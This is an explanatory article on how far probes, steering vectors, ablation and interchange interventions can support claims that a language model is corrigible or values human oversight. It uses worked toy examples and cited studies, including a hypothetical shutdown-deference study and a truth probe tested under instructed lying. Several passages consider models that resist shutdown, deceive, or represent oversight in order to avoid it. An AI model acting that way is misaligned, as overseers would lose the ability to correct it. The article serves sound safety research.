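# Causal and Correlational Readings of Probes and Steering Vectors in Claims about Model Dispositions

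## Probes, steering vectors and claims about dispositions

A large language model converts text into long lists of numbers, passes them through many layers of arithmetic and produces a probability for each possible next word or word fragment. Interpretability researchers study the numbers inside these layers, often with probes and steering vectors. A probe is a small classifier that predicts a label from the numbers. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to the model's own while it runs to change its output. Safety researchers use both to study traits such as honesty or willingness to be shut down. Some then conclude that a model has the trait, or even that it values human oversight.

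In a hypothetical study, a team collects answers in which a model either defers to its human overseers or resists them. A probe distinguishes the two kinds of answer with 95% accuracy. When the team adds the probe's direction to the model's activations, the model accepts shutdown more often. The team claims to have located the model's respect for human oversight.

The probe's 95% accuracy shows that something inside the model correlates with the difference between the two sets of answers. That could be deference, but it could also be politeness or length if the deferential answers happened to be more polite or shorter. The steering experiment shows that steering along one direction, at one strength and on one set of prompts, raises the rate of acceptance. It leaves open whether the model relies on that direction without steering, and how it would behave in shutdown scenarios unlike those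 the team tried.

### Activations and directions

Text enters a model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer and each token position the model computes a list of numbers, its activation at that place. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, these lists form the residual stream, a running total that each layer reads from and adds to. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write one layer's work as two additions. If x is the residual stream at position i when the layer begins, then

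x̃ = x + Attn(x₁, …, xᵢ)

x_next = x̃ + MLP(x̃)

Attn (attention) brings in information from the current token and earlier ones, and MLP (a small network inside the layer) processes each position separately. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the total into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Because layers add to the total instead of overwriting it, a vector that an experimenter adds at an early layer stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it, and every later layer can respond to it.

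An activation is a list of numbers, so it can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number, called activation space. A direction d is a vector of length 1 in that space. The component of an activation h along d is the number h·d, found by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products. For example, with two entries instead of thousands, h = (2, 1) and d = (0.6, 0.8) give h·d = 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.

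The assumption that a concept corresponds to a direction is usually called the linear representation hypothesis. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) collect cases for and against it. Days of the week, for instance, lie on a circle in some models. They argue that a claim that a concept corresponds to a direction is well defined only if it specifies the model, the place in the model, the definition of the concept and the dataset. The definition can greatly affect the result. In a model of the board game Othello, probes told black pieces from white with 62–75% accuracy, but told the mover's own pieces from the opponent's with 99% accuracy.

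### Reading a direction, adding it and removing it

Suppose the invented team has four activations of two numbers each. The deferential answers gave (4, 5) and (6, 5), and the resistant ones (1, 2) and (3, 0).

A linear probe computes a score, w·h + b, where training sets the weights w and the offset b so that the sign of the score matches the label. With w = (1, 1) and b = −5, the deferential answers score 4 and 6 and the resistant ones both score −2, so the probe classifies every answer correctly. A probe with w = (1, 0) and b = −3.5 also classifies every answer correctly, even though it ignores the second number, so perfect accuracy does not single out a direction. Perfect accuracy also does not involve the rest of the model. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, defines a probe as a function from an activation to a probability for each label,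 and nothing in that function feeds back into the network.

A difference of means needs no training. The deferential average is (5, 5) and the resistant average is (2, 1), so the difference is v = (3, 4). Dividing v by its length, 5, gives the direction d = (0.6, 0.8). Arditi and colleagues compute such a vector from harmful and harmless instructions at each layer and several token positions, and keep the one that performs best on a separate validation set. They note that the length is also informative, since it measures the distance between the two averages.

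Steering replaces h with h + αv, where α sets the strength and a negative α reverses the direction. Starting from the resistant average (2, 1), α = 1 gives (5, 5), exactly the deferential average, and α = 0.5 gives the midpoint, (3.5, 3). An experimenter can also choose α = 10, which gives (32, 41), far from any activation in the dataset. An effect at that strength may provide little evidence of how the model behaves in ordinary use.

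Ablation removes the component along d by replacing h with h − (h·d)d. For h = (2, 1), the component is 2, so the result is (2, 1) − (1.2, 1.6) = (0.8, −0.6). Ablation maps the deferential average (5, 5) to the same point. After ablation, no linear probe can separate the four answers in this toy case, but in a space of thousands of dimensions, other directions may still encode the difference.

The two interventions also differ in where they are applied. Arditi and colleagues add their vector at one layer, across all token positions, but ablate the direction at every layer and position. The interventions also test different things, because adding a direction can change a model's behavior even if the model doesn't need that direction to produce the behavior. In *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), adding a direction reliably changed the language in which models wrote, while removing it had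 strong effects only in some settings and never completely removed language identity. The direction is a useful part of a representation that probably extends well beyond it.

### Three levels of causal question

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels: association, intervention and counterfactuals. Evidence at one level does not support a claim at the next. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies this scheme to a model's refusal of harmful requests.

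| Level | Question about refusal | What a positive result licenses | What it does not license |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do certain activations correlate with refusal? | Refusal is decodable from this layer. | The model represents refusal here, or this layer computes it. |
| Intervention | Does changing the activations change refusal? | Intervening here changes refusal under the tested conditions. | This is the refusal mechanism, or the effect extends to new jailbreaks. |
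| Counterfactual | For one prompt on which a jailbreak worked, what change would have caused a refusal? | In this run, that change would have caused a refusal. | The change works on other prompts. |

(A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get past a model's safety training.)

A test of association compares p(y | h), the probability of refusal y given the activation h, with the overall rate p(y). A test of intervention compares p(y | do(h := h̃)) with that rate, where "do" means that the experimenter set the activation to h̃ instead of waiting for it to occur. If an earlier layer encodes another concept that drives both h and the refusal, h will predict refusal well, but changing h may have no effect on refusal.

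A counterfactual concerns a single run that has already happened. Joshi and colleagues use a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and ask what it would have written if layer 5 had held the activation it has for the Colosseum. Pearl's method for answering such questions is to infer the background conditions of the actual run, change the one variable, and compute the outcome with those conditions held fixed. Joshi and colleagues hold that ordinary activation patching performs only the second step, so most counterfactual claims in interpretability are really interventional. This seems too strict for raw activations. When a network's weights and random choices are fixed, the background conditions are already known, and anyone can rerun the same prompt with layer 5 altered. Counterfactuals about concepts are harder. To find out what the model would have done had it been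 less deferential, one must know which change to the activations makes it less deferential but otherwise the same, and rerunning the model doesn't reveal this.

The invented team's probe provides evidence of association, and its steering provides evidence from intervention, but its announcement claims more than the two support. Such overstatement in wording is common. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues used language models as annotators and found that 53.5% of the 185 claims they could score were worded in a way that could be read as a stronger causal claim than the method supports. The share falls to 47% if conventional phrases such as "the circuit" are not counted. They warn that the figure does not show the findings themselves are unreliable, because researchers often write "encodes" when they mean "is decodable from".

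### Four claims of rising strength

Pearl's levels classify evidence, so a separate scale is needed for the conclusions people draw about a model's character. Its four claims, from weakest to strongest, are that the information is decodable, that the model uses it, that it governs a stable disposition, and that the model values the thing represented.

Decodability is correlational and can be measured. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, uses mutual information, I(R, z) = H(R) − H(R | z), where R is an internal state, z is the feature of interest and H is entropy, the average surprise at learning a value. If half of the invented team's answers are deferential and the probe errs equally often on both kinds, its 95% accuracy corresponds to about 0.71 bits out of a possible 1. That is a lot of information, but carrying information is easy. Yetman's example is a street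 map of Toronto, which also carries information about the ink available at the factory where it was printed, though nobody uses that information to navigate.

A model uses the information only if its behaviour depends on the state in a way that fits the content. Harding requires this for representation, and also requires that the state be able to misrepresent. Yetman drops the misrepresentation condition and requires that the state play a causal part in robust behaviour related to the feature. Their disagreement about scope matters more here. Harding ties representation to a particular task, while Yetman wants it to explain behaviour across all the tasks where the feature is relevant, as a map helps with any journey in the city. On Harding's account, a direction could represent deference in a multiple-choice test and nowhere else. Claims about dispositions need something closer to Yetman's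 account.

Successfully steering a model with a vector does not show that the model uses what the vector represents in its own computation. Joshi and colleagues call a working steering vector a control handle, because it may mix several concepts, be one of many vectors that would work equally well, or exploit a shortcut that the model does not otherwise use. Ablation comes closer to showing use, as do interchange interventions, which copy in activations from another run of the same model. *Representation Without Control* (2026) treats sensitivity in behaviour, readout from activations and causal control as separate standards of evidence, any of which a model may meet without meeting the others.

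A disposition is a stable tendency to act in a certain way across a range of circumstances, including ones that nobody has yet observed. A glass on a shelf is fragile even if nobody has dropped it. Most of the experiments on oversight concern the disposition called corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, modification or shutdown by authorised humans. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) brought the word into AI safety. MIRI's *New paper* (2014), which announced the report that introduced the idea, calls a system corrigible if it "cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention" even though rational agents have default incentives to resist. The term was coined for cases where those incentives are present, so a model that accepts shutdown when it has no task to finish and nothing to lose has not yet been tested in the relevant case.

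A claim about a model's corrigibility also covers prompts outside the experiment, and generalizing this way is risky with language models. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that their beliefs depend far more on context than those of humans or animals, and that they readily take the description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. Rewriting a shutdown scenario may therefore change what the model believes, or only the role it is playing. *EigenBench* (2025) compared five models under five persona prompts and attributed 21% of the variance in their value-alignment scores to the model and 79% to the persona. The model's 21% is enough stability across personas to speak of dispositions, though the persona mattered far more in this test.

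Behavioural tests across many scenarios can support a claim about a disposition without any probe, but they do less well at finding its cause. Yetman imagines a driver, Maha, who collects her children from a school she has never driven to from her present location. She may have used a map, tried every route, or followed a habit of turning right that happened to lead there, and we cannot tell which from her arrival. Measurements inside a model are attractive because they might distinguish between such causes. The invented team would need measurements showing that the same internal state drives acceptance of shutdown in scenarios that differ in wording, role and what the model stands to lose.

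Valuing oversight takes more than being disposed to accept it. Even on the purely dispositional view that *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes, whether a system has beliefs and desires depends on everything it is disposed to do. Its dispositions as a whole must fit an agent that pursues what it wants in light of what it believes. Accepting shutdown fits several explanations. The model may follow whatever instruction came last, imitate the agreeable assistants in its training data, or want human control to continue. These explanations predict different behavior in other situations, for example when the latest instruction is to help someone disable an oversight system. Yetman limits his account to representations that are meant to fit the world, as a map does, and sets aside those that the world is meant to fit, such as goals. A model could therefore meet all of his conditions for representing human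 oversight and use that representation to avoid it.

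## Information that a probe can read but the model does not use

Suppose a model's activation has two entries, h₁ and h₂, each either 1 or −1. The model accepts shutdown when h₂ = 1 and refuses when h₂ = −1, and no later computation uses h₁. On 95% of inputs h₁ equals h₂, so a probe that reads only h₁ predicts the model's answer with 95% accuracy. Yet setting h₁ to zero or reversing its sign changes none of the model's answers.

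Training does not necessarily remove a number like h₁, which may carry over from the input or remain because an earlier layer used it. In a real model, nobody knows in advance which of thousands of directions the later layers use. Researchers first encountered this problem when they probed language models for grammar, and most of the standard controls come from that work.

### Random labels and unneeded properties

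By 2019, probes could read parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model, with about 97% accuracy. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked how much of that accuracy came from the probe's own learning. Their control task gives every word in the vocabulary a random tag and keeps it fixed in all contexts. If "dog" draws the tag for adverbs, it counts as an adverb in every sentence. Because the tags are arbitrary, a probe can learn them only by memorising them word by word. Hewitt and Liang then define

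selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points, so its high accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. ELMo's first layer scored 0.6 points higher than the second on real tags, but the second layer's selectivity was 5.4 points higher.

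*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks because giving each word a fixed random tag can create a rather trivial task that looks nothing like natural language. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), control accuracy dropped substantially when the probes read a randomly initialised model instead of a trained one, so the control score depends on the activations as well as the probe. Control tasks are still used, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, presents them as a baseline for probes.

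A selective probe can still read something the model ignores. The probe on h₁ would score about 50% on random labels, so its selectivity would be about 45 points. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) found a related separation during training. They tracked the selectivity of probes for 12 linguistic properties and how much the training loss's sensitivity was concentrated on the directions those probes read. Probe performance usually kept rising, while for parts of speech the concentration peaked early and then declined.

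In *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy tested whether probes can read a property that the training task does not require. They trained models on natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They kept only pairs whose main verbs were both in the past tense, so tense never varied and could not help with the task. Probes still read tense from these models with 78–83% accuracy, against 50% for guessing. Accuracy was 80–83% for models trained on equally many ordinary pairs.

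Much of this information came from the pretrained word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represented each word at the start of training. When the team started from random embeddings instead, probe accuracy fell to 61–64%, again about the same for both kinds of training data. The team then tried an artificial task in which a model judged whether two strings began with the same letter, a or b, and inserted the letter c at random into half of the strings. Although c was pure noise, probes detected it well above chance, but less accurately in smaller models.

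These were small models that learned a single task. A large language model learns to predict text of every kind, so most properties, including tense, help it with some of that text. Finding out whether it uses a property at a given layer for a given output requires a different test.

### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, proposed such a test: remove a property from the activations and see whether the model's predictions suffer. They applied it to BERT, a language model from 2018 that predicts words from the text on both sides. Their removal method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), repeats a form of ablation:

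1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property, such as part of speech.
2. Remove the directions that the classifier reads from every activation.
3. Train a new classifier on what is left, and repeat until it beats guessing the commonest label by no more than one percentage point.

Removing many directions can damage a model regardless of what they encode, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions. If that did as much harm, they drew no conclusion about whether the model used the property. In another control, they gave the model the correct labels for the property and retrained the layers that follow the point of removal. Recovery suggested that losing the property had caused the damage.

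The table shows their results for BERT's final layer, where the unaltered model predicted about 94% of words correctly. The task is easy in this setting because the word is visible in the input.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical dependency | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Fine part of speech | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
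| Coarse part of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Phrase boundaries appear to be a real-model example of h₁, because a probe reads them well above the 59% that guessing achieves, but removing them did no harm. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from removal. Six properties are few, but enough to show that a high probe score can be a poor guide to whether the model uses a property. The 87-point drop for dependencies is less convincing than it looks, because removing 738 directions from BERT's 768-dimensional activations leaves little information of any kind, and removing random directions did nearly as much damage.

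The result for phrase boundaries also applies only to the layer where the team removed them. In runs that hid the target word, removing phrase boundaries had the largest effect in the middle layers. BERT may therefore use phrase boundaries in earlier layers and carry them to the end without using them again. A claim that a model does not use some information has to specify which part of the model and which output it covers.

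### A truth probe in Gemma

A probe's direction can affect behaviour even if much of what the probe weights heavily does not. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) studied a probe for truth in Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The prompts presented factual statements and told the model to give the wrong answer, True or False, to each. At layer 20 the probe separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98, meaning it would rank a random true statement above a random false one 98% of the time.

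To take the probe apart, the team used a sparse autoencoder. This is a network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of directions from a fixed dictionary, most of them with a weight of zero. Here the dictionary had 16,384 directions, known as features. If dᵢ is the direction of feature i and fᵢ its strength in a particular activation, the probe's score is approximately

w·h ≈ Σ fᵢ (w·dᵢ)

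Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features by their alignment with the probe, |w·dᵢ|, and again by the gradient, which estimates how much a small change in fᵢ would shift the model's preference for True over False. The top 100 features of each ranking had 12 in common, far more than the 0.6 expected by chance but a small part of either list. The overlap stayed between 11% and 14% for lists of 16 to 200 features.

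They then subtracted selected features from the activation and counted how many answers changed. Removing 16 features near the top of both rankings changed 13% of answers, and removing 54 changed 27%. Removing equally large sets that ranked high only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random sets changed 1%. Removing the probe-only features changed the probe's score by 24%, compared with 5% for the shared features. The probe-only features were therefore active in the model but had much less effect on its answers.

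An intervention can also change answers by breaking the model. To check for this, the team measured how often the output was still a valid True or False, and it always was. This is a lenient test for one-word answers, but two other measurements support the result. Removing the shared features took away only 5.7% of the activation's length, while removing the 16 features most aligned with the probe took away 13.9% and changed fewer answers. Removing the shared features also changed more answers when the team chose features on half of the data and tested them on the other half, though the gap narrowed to 12% against 8.5%.

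Removing the truth direction as a whole changed 18% of answers, so the model does use it, unlike h₁. The probe's weights alone did not identify the features behind this effect. Features chosen by the gradient ranking alone did no better, changing 5% of answers. Sixteen features chosen by both alignment and activation strength changed 17.6%, so the probe did contain useful information about the mechanism.

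The study covers one main task, one model and one layer. In a run on 800 statements, removing shared features changed 86 answers from True to False and only 4 from False to True. Part of this imbalance arose because the model had answered True 710 times before the intervention, but the flip rate was also higher for True answers (12%) than for False answers (4%). Accuracy fell from 40% to 33%, so the intervention did not make the model more truthful. These features affect the model's tendency to answer True, but the experiment does not show that they control deception.

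### Correct information and wrong answers

In a safety-critical task, unused information matters because the model might have given a better answer with it. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) compared probe readings with the model's written answers on 400 short medical cases, 144 of which contained a hazard that required action. Probes on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct distinguished hazardous cases from benign ones with an AUROC of 0.982, but the model's written answers flagged only 65 of the 144 hazards (45%).

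The team then tried four ways of correcting the misses:

- In Steerling-8B, a model with built-in medical concepts, the best setting of hazard concepts fixed 17 of 85 misses but spoiled 25 of 47 correct detections. Suppressing random concepts fixed 26 and spoiled 29.
- Setting hazard-related sparse autoencoder features in Qwen to their average level in detected hazards changed no classification, and neither did doubling that level.
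- Adding the difference between the average activations of detected and missed hazards at layer 22 fixed 16 of 79 misses and spoiled 5 of 65 detections at high strength. At low strength it fixed 6 and spoiled 6.
- A similar vector at layer 23 gave the best result, fixing 19 of 79 misses and spoiling 4 of 65 detections. The team did not complete a random-direction control at that strength. At a tenth of it, a random direction did about as well as the vector.

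Basu and colleagues call the difference between 98% and 45% a gap between knowledge and action, but part of it comes from the measurement. The 98% is an AUROC and the 45% is the share of hazards detected, so subtracting one from the other has no clear meaning. The 45% also relied on a keyword list that missed many suitable recommendations, and a refined list raised it to 73%.

The evidence for internal knowledge is also weaker than it looks. Physicians wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, while 188 of the 256 benign ones were real patient messages. A classifier that detected only the source of the text would therefore be right on 80% of cases. The probes already reached 0.96 at layer 0, before most of the model's computation, which suggests that wording alone may account for much of their success. Testing the probes separately on each source would show how much of their accuracy comes from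 detecting hazards. Even so, the study shows that finding a highly accurate probe does not provide a reliable way to correct the output.

Outside medical triage, models can also represent partisan content without acting on it. *Decodable but Not Actionable* (Liang, Cheng and Wajid, 2026) reports a similar gap for geometry in eight models. Probes identified relations such as "parallel" or "tangent" from descriptions of technical drawings with F1 scores of about 0.7 (1 is perfect and guessing gives 0.125). When the models themselves chose among the same labels, they scored between 0.03 and 0.34. Probes scored much lower with shuffled labels or untrained models.

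The comparison favours the probes, because they had thousands of labelled examples and the models had none. When Liang and colleagues fine-tuned three of the models on only 400 labelled pairs, the models' answers improved substantially. Similarly, if a model represents its overseers but does not use that information, a small amount of further training could lead it to do so.

### When removal changes nothing

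Ravichander and colleagues argued that a null result is more informative than a drop in performance. If a model does its task just as well after researchers suppress a property, it does not need the property, whereas a drop could have other causes. But this reasoning assumes that the suppression worked. Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that INLP removes only what a linear classifier can find. When they removed coarse part-of-speech information from one of BERT's first seven layers, later layers recovered most of it, and probe accuracy there was only 6 to 13 points lower than usual.

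Kumar, Tan and Sharma proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) that a probe may give weight to correlated features even when the concept's own features are enough for perfect accuracy. Removing the probe's direction can then damage other information and leave part of the concept in place. They name amnesic probing as one of the affected methods.

Both failures occur in the two-number model when a difference of means replaces the trained probe. To remove h₁, a researcher might compare inputs where h₁ = 1 with inputs where h₁ = −1. Because the entries agree 95% of the time, the averages are (1, 0.9) and (−1, −0.9), so the direction between them mixes h₁ with h₂. Ablating this direction turns (1, 1) into about (−0.05, 0.06). This shrinks h₂, the number the model reads, from 1 to 0.06, so a little noise could now change the answer. When the entries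 disagree, (1, −1) becomes (0.94, −1.05), and h₁ barely changes.

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeats three of the BERT experiments. With INLP, random removal did more damage than targeted removal for two properties. For dependencies, word accuracy was 8.7% after targeted removal and 4.7% after random removal. The paper also tests mean projection, which removes only one direction per label, based on differences between averages. With this method, accuracy was 79.5% after targeted removal and 94.0% after random removal. BERT seems to use dependency information at this layer, but removing it more precisely with mean projection lowered accuracy by about 15 points, compared with more than 80 for INLP. LEACE, a method that guarantees the removal of all linear information, gave similar contrasts.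 The team lacked the data to repeat the tests on phrase boundaries, which gave the clearest null results in the original study.

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measure the two failures separately. Completeness is how thoroughly an intervention changes the target property, and selectivity is how little it changes others. (Hewitt and Liang's selectivity is a different quantity.) To measure both, they use validation probes trained on separate data. For the removal of a property with k possible values,

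completeness = 1 − k/(k − 1) × δ(P, U)

P is the validation probe's probabilities after removal, U gives every value the same probability, and δ is half the sum of the absolute differences between P and U. If the probe still gives "plural" a probability of 90% and "singular" 10%, δ is 0.4 and completeness is only 0.2.

Canby and colleagues tested this on BERT's choice between singular and plural verbs. At the final layer, INLP, which removes the property, reached a completeness of 0.33. AlterRep, which uses the same classifiers to switch the property to its opposite value, reached 1.00 with only slightly lower selectivity (0.72 against 0.78). At most of the strengths tested, AlterRep reduced BERT's accuracy on the task from 98.6% to nearly zero, a much larger drop than INLP caused. A researcher who used only INLP would have underestimated how much changing grammatical number can affect BERT's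 choice of verb.

The low score for removal may partly reflect how it was measured. English has no sentence whose subject is neither singular nor plural, so the validation probes were never trained on activations like those left after number is erased. Deference would pose the same problem, because it is unclear what a neutral activation should look like. Switching between the values found in deferential and resistant answers is a clearer test. If behaviour stays the same, separate probes should confirm that the switch took effect and persisted in later layers, and the same procedure should be shown to change behaviour when applied to a property the model is known to use. Even if both checks succeed, the model may use the information at another layer or in situations the test did not cover.

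## Interchange interventions and causal abstraction

Removing a property can leave a model in a state that no real input would produce. An interchange intervention instead replaces a value inside the model with one the model computed for another input. Researchers need a prediction of what this replacement should change in order to judge the result, and in causal abstraction that prediction comes from a simpler causal model.

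*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the method with a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. A high-level causal model, which is a small set of variables with a rule for computing each one, first computes S = x + y and then outputs S + z. An alignment assigns each variable to a place where the network might store it. The test uses a base input, such as (1, 2, 3), and a source input, such as (4, 5, 6). In the causal model, replacing the base's S with the source's changes the output from 6 to 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. If the network stores S at the aligned place, copying the state there from the source run into the base run should also change the network's output from 6 to 12.

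A successful probe does not guarantee that a unit plays the causal role of the variable it encodes. In one of the paper's toy networks, the first of three hidden units holds x + y, the second x + y + z and the third z, but the output depends only on the second. A probe on the first unit reads x + y perfectly. But neither of the first two units plays the part of S, since copying the first from the source run leaves the output at 6 and copying the second changes it to 15.

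Let N(b, s) be the network's output for base b after the copy from source s, and C(b, s) the causal model's output after the matching replacement. The causal model is an abstraction of the network, under a given alignment, if the two outputs agree for every pair of inputs. Real networks rarely manage this, so researchers report the share of pairs that agree, called interchange intervention accuracy (IIA):

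IIA = (number of pairs with N(b, s) = C(b, s)) / (number of pairs tested)

### A relation that probes found almost everywhere

Geiger, Lu and colleagues applied the test to natural language inference, using sentence pairs that a program generated from templates. In one example, the premise "not every sad baker fairly admits not every odd idea" entails a hypothesis which means that some baker admits some idea. The algorithm that labelled the dataset compares aligned words first, then phrases and finally whole sentences. One of its intermediate variables is the relation between the two object phrases, here "odd idea" and "idea". Every odd idea is an idea, so the first phrase entails the second.

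The team fine-tuned a BERT model on this task, and it labelled 88.5% of test pairs correctly, while an older kind of recurrent network reached 46.3%. The team wanted to know whether BERT, like the labelling algorithm, works out the relation between the object phrases and uses it for its answer. If it does, a swap can change this relation alone. For example, if the source example has the unrelated objects "book" and "chair", copying its object relation into the baker example should change the label from entailment to neutral while leaving the bakers and the verbs as they were.

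The team took 1,000 examples that the network had labelled correctly and tested all one million ordered pairs at each location (one token position at one layer). Each swap copied the entire activation at that location from one example into the other, which Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) call whole-state patching in *Whose Effect Is It?* For the object relation, the team tested the adjectives and nouns of both object phrases and BERT's special marker tokens. For comparison, they trained probes on 12,800 examples to read the same relation.

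The probes found the object relation at nearly every location. Subtracting their accuracy on random labels, as Hewitt and Liang recommend, made little difference because that accuracy was close to chance. The swaps had the predicted effect at only a few locations, and the best match was in the fourth layer, at the adjective of the premise's object phrase. BERT therefore carries the relation at many locations where the relation has little influence on the answer, at least when one changes a single location at a time.

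Parts of the design favoured a positive result. Training also included the phrase pairs on their own, labelled with their relations, and without these extra examples BERT's test accuracy fell to 54.5%. The team therefore had good reason to expect the variable to exist, and researchers looking for deference usually lack such a reason. The summary measure was also lenient. For each variable, the team looked for the largest subset of the 1,000 examples in which every swap, in both directions, gave the predicted output. The subset had to include at least one pair whose answer was predicted to change, but swaps that correctly left the answer unchanged could account for much of its size. The comparison between locations is stronger evidence because its success rates include only pairs for which the causal model predicts a change.

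### Learning which part of a state to swap

Swapping a whole activation copies everything in it, including information unrelated to the variable. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) proposed distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns which smaller part of the activation to copy.

They explain the need for it with a network that receives two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should output True only if both are 1. Its hidden state is the input rotated by 20 degrees, and it outputs True if h₁ + h₂ exceeds 1.8. For the base (0, 1) the state is (−0.34, 0.94), and for the source (1, 1) it is (0.60, 1.28). Replacing the base's first input with the source's should give True. Copying h₁ alone produces (0.60, 0.94), which sums to 1.54, so the network outputs False. The first input's value lies along the direction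 d = (0.94, 0.34), and copying the component along d gives

h_b + ((h_s − h_b)·d) d = (−0.34, 0.94) + 1 × (0.94, 0.34) = (0.60, 1.28)

This sums to 1.88, so the output is True.

In this example the right direction follows from the network's weights. For a large network, DAS searches for it:

1. Choose a causal model, a variable in it, a location in the network and a number k of directions to swap.
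2. Start with a random rotation of activation space and take the first k rotated axes as the candidate subspace.
3. Run the network on a base and a source input, and replace the base activation's components along those k axes with the source's.
4. Rotate back, let the network finish the base run and compare its output with the causal model's prediction, C(b, s).
5. Adjust the rotation by gradient descent so that the predicted output becomes more probable. The network's own weights stay fixed.
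6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for many pairs, then measure IIA on pairs that played no part in the training.

If the k learned directions form the columns of a matrix Q, the swap replaces h_b with h_b + QQᵀ(h_s − h_b). *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes this as activation patching in a transformed basis, with a leftover subspace for activity that the causal model leaves out. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) extends the method to learn k as well.

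Geiger, Wu and colleagues tested DAS on a small network that computes whether two pairs of objects are both equal or both unequal, (w = x) = (y = z). For a causal model that computes both equalities first, DAS reached an IIA of 100% in the first layer, while the best alignment with whole neurons reached 73%. For a causal model that only stores w until the last step, IIA stayed near 50%, which is chance. These figures come from the same input pairs used to learn the rotation, so they may be somewhat too high, but the gap between the two causal models is large.

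Their second experiment shows that a perfect score can mislead. A BERT model classified sentence pairs that differ in one word, such as "taxi" and "car". DAS found a subspace with 100% IIA for a variable recording whether one word entails the other. They then learned a second rotation inside that subspace, which split it into one part for each word with an IIA of up to 98%. The subspace held the two words, and later layers could still work out the relation between them. A similar attempt to find w inside the subspace for w = x failed in the equality network, so that network seems to have computed the relation itself.

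### Authorised or polite

The invented team can use the same method to study why its model accepts shutdown. Under the authorisation rule, the model complies if an authorised overseer makes the request, and under the politeness rule, it complies if the request is polite. Each rule is a causal model with one intermediate variable. In the team's original data, every overseer is polite and every stranger is rude, so the two rules make identical predictions for every swap. Joshi and colleagues describe the same problem with sentiment and topic, which no method can separate if they always change together.

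The team therefore writes requests from rude overseers and polite strangers, and runs 100 swaps at one location:

| Base request | Source request | Authorisation rule | Politeness rule | Pairs | Model complied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rude stranger | Polite overseer | Comply | Comply | 30 | 29 |
| Polite overseer | Rude stranger | Refuse | Refuse | 30 | 2 |
| Rude stranger | Rude overseer | Comply | Refuse | 10 | 3 |
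| Rude stranger | Polite stranger | Refuse | Comply | 10 | 7 |
| Polite overseer | Rude overseer | Comply | Refuse | 10 | 2 |
| Polite overseer | Polite stranger | Refuse | Comply | 10 | 8 |

The authorisation rule predicts 29 + 28 + 3 + 3 + 2 + 2 = 67 of the 100 answers, an IIA of 67%. The politeness rule predicts 29 + 28 + 7 + 7 + 8 + 8 = 87, an IIA of 87%. If the location had no influence, every base request would keep its original answer and both rules would score 20%. Compared with that baseline, 67% might look like decent support for the authorisation rule if it were reported without the politeness rule's score.

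Only the last four rows can distinguish the rules, and on those rows the authorisation rule scores 25% and the politeness rule 75%. If there had been 90 swaps of the first two kinds and 10 of the others, with the same success rates, the authorisation rule would have scored 88% overall and the politeness rule 93%, and both would have looked well supported. An IIA is therefore weak evidence for a rule unless we also know the mix of pairs and the best rival rule's score on the same pairs.

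The team could have learned some of this without swaps, by watching how the model answers rude overseers and polite strangers. The swaps also show that what the model stores at the location affects its answer, and that the effect follows politeness more often than authority.

Suppose a different location scored 100% for the authorisation rule. It might hold only the model's final answer, because under that rule authorisation determines the answer, and copying either one has the same effect. Varying the question can distinguish them. Suppose some prompts end with "Will you comply?" and others with "Will you refuse?". The base is a stranger's request ending with "Will you refuse?" and the source is an overseer's request ending with "Will you comply?", so the model answers yes to both. Copying the requester's authority into the base should change its answer to no, whereas copying the final answer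 would leave it at yes. The location could also hold just the requester's name, which later layers compare with a list of overseers, much as BERT's subspace held two words.

### Alignment maps that fit any algorithm

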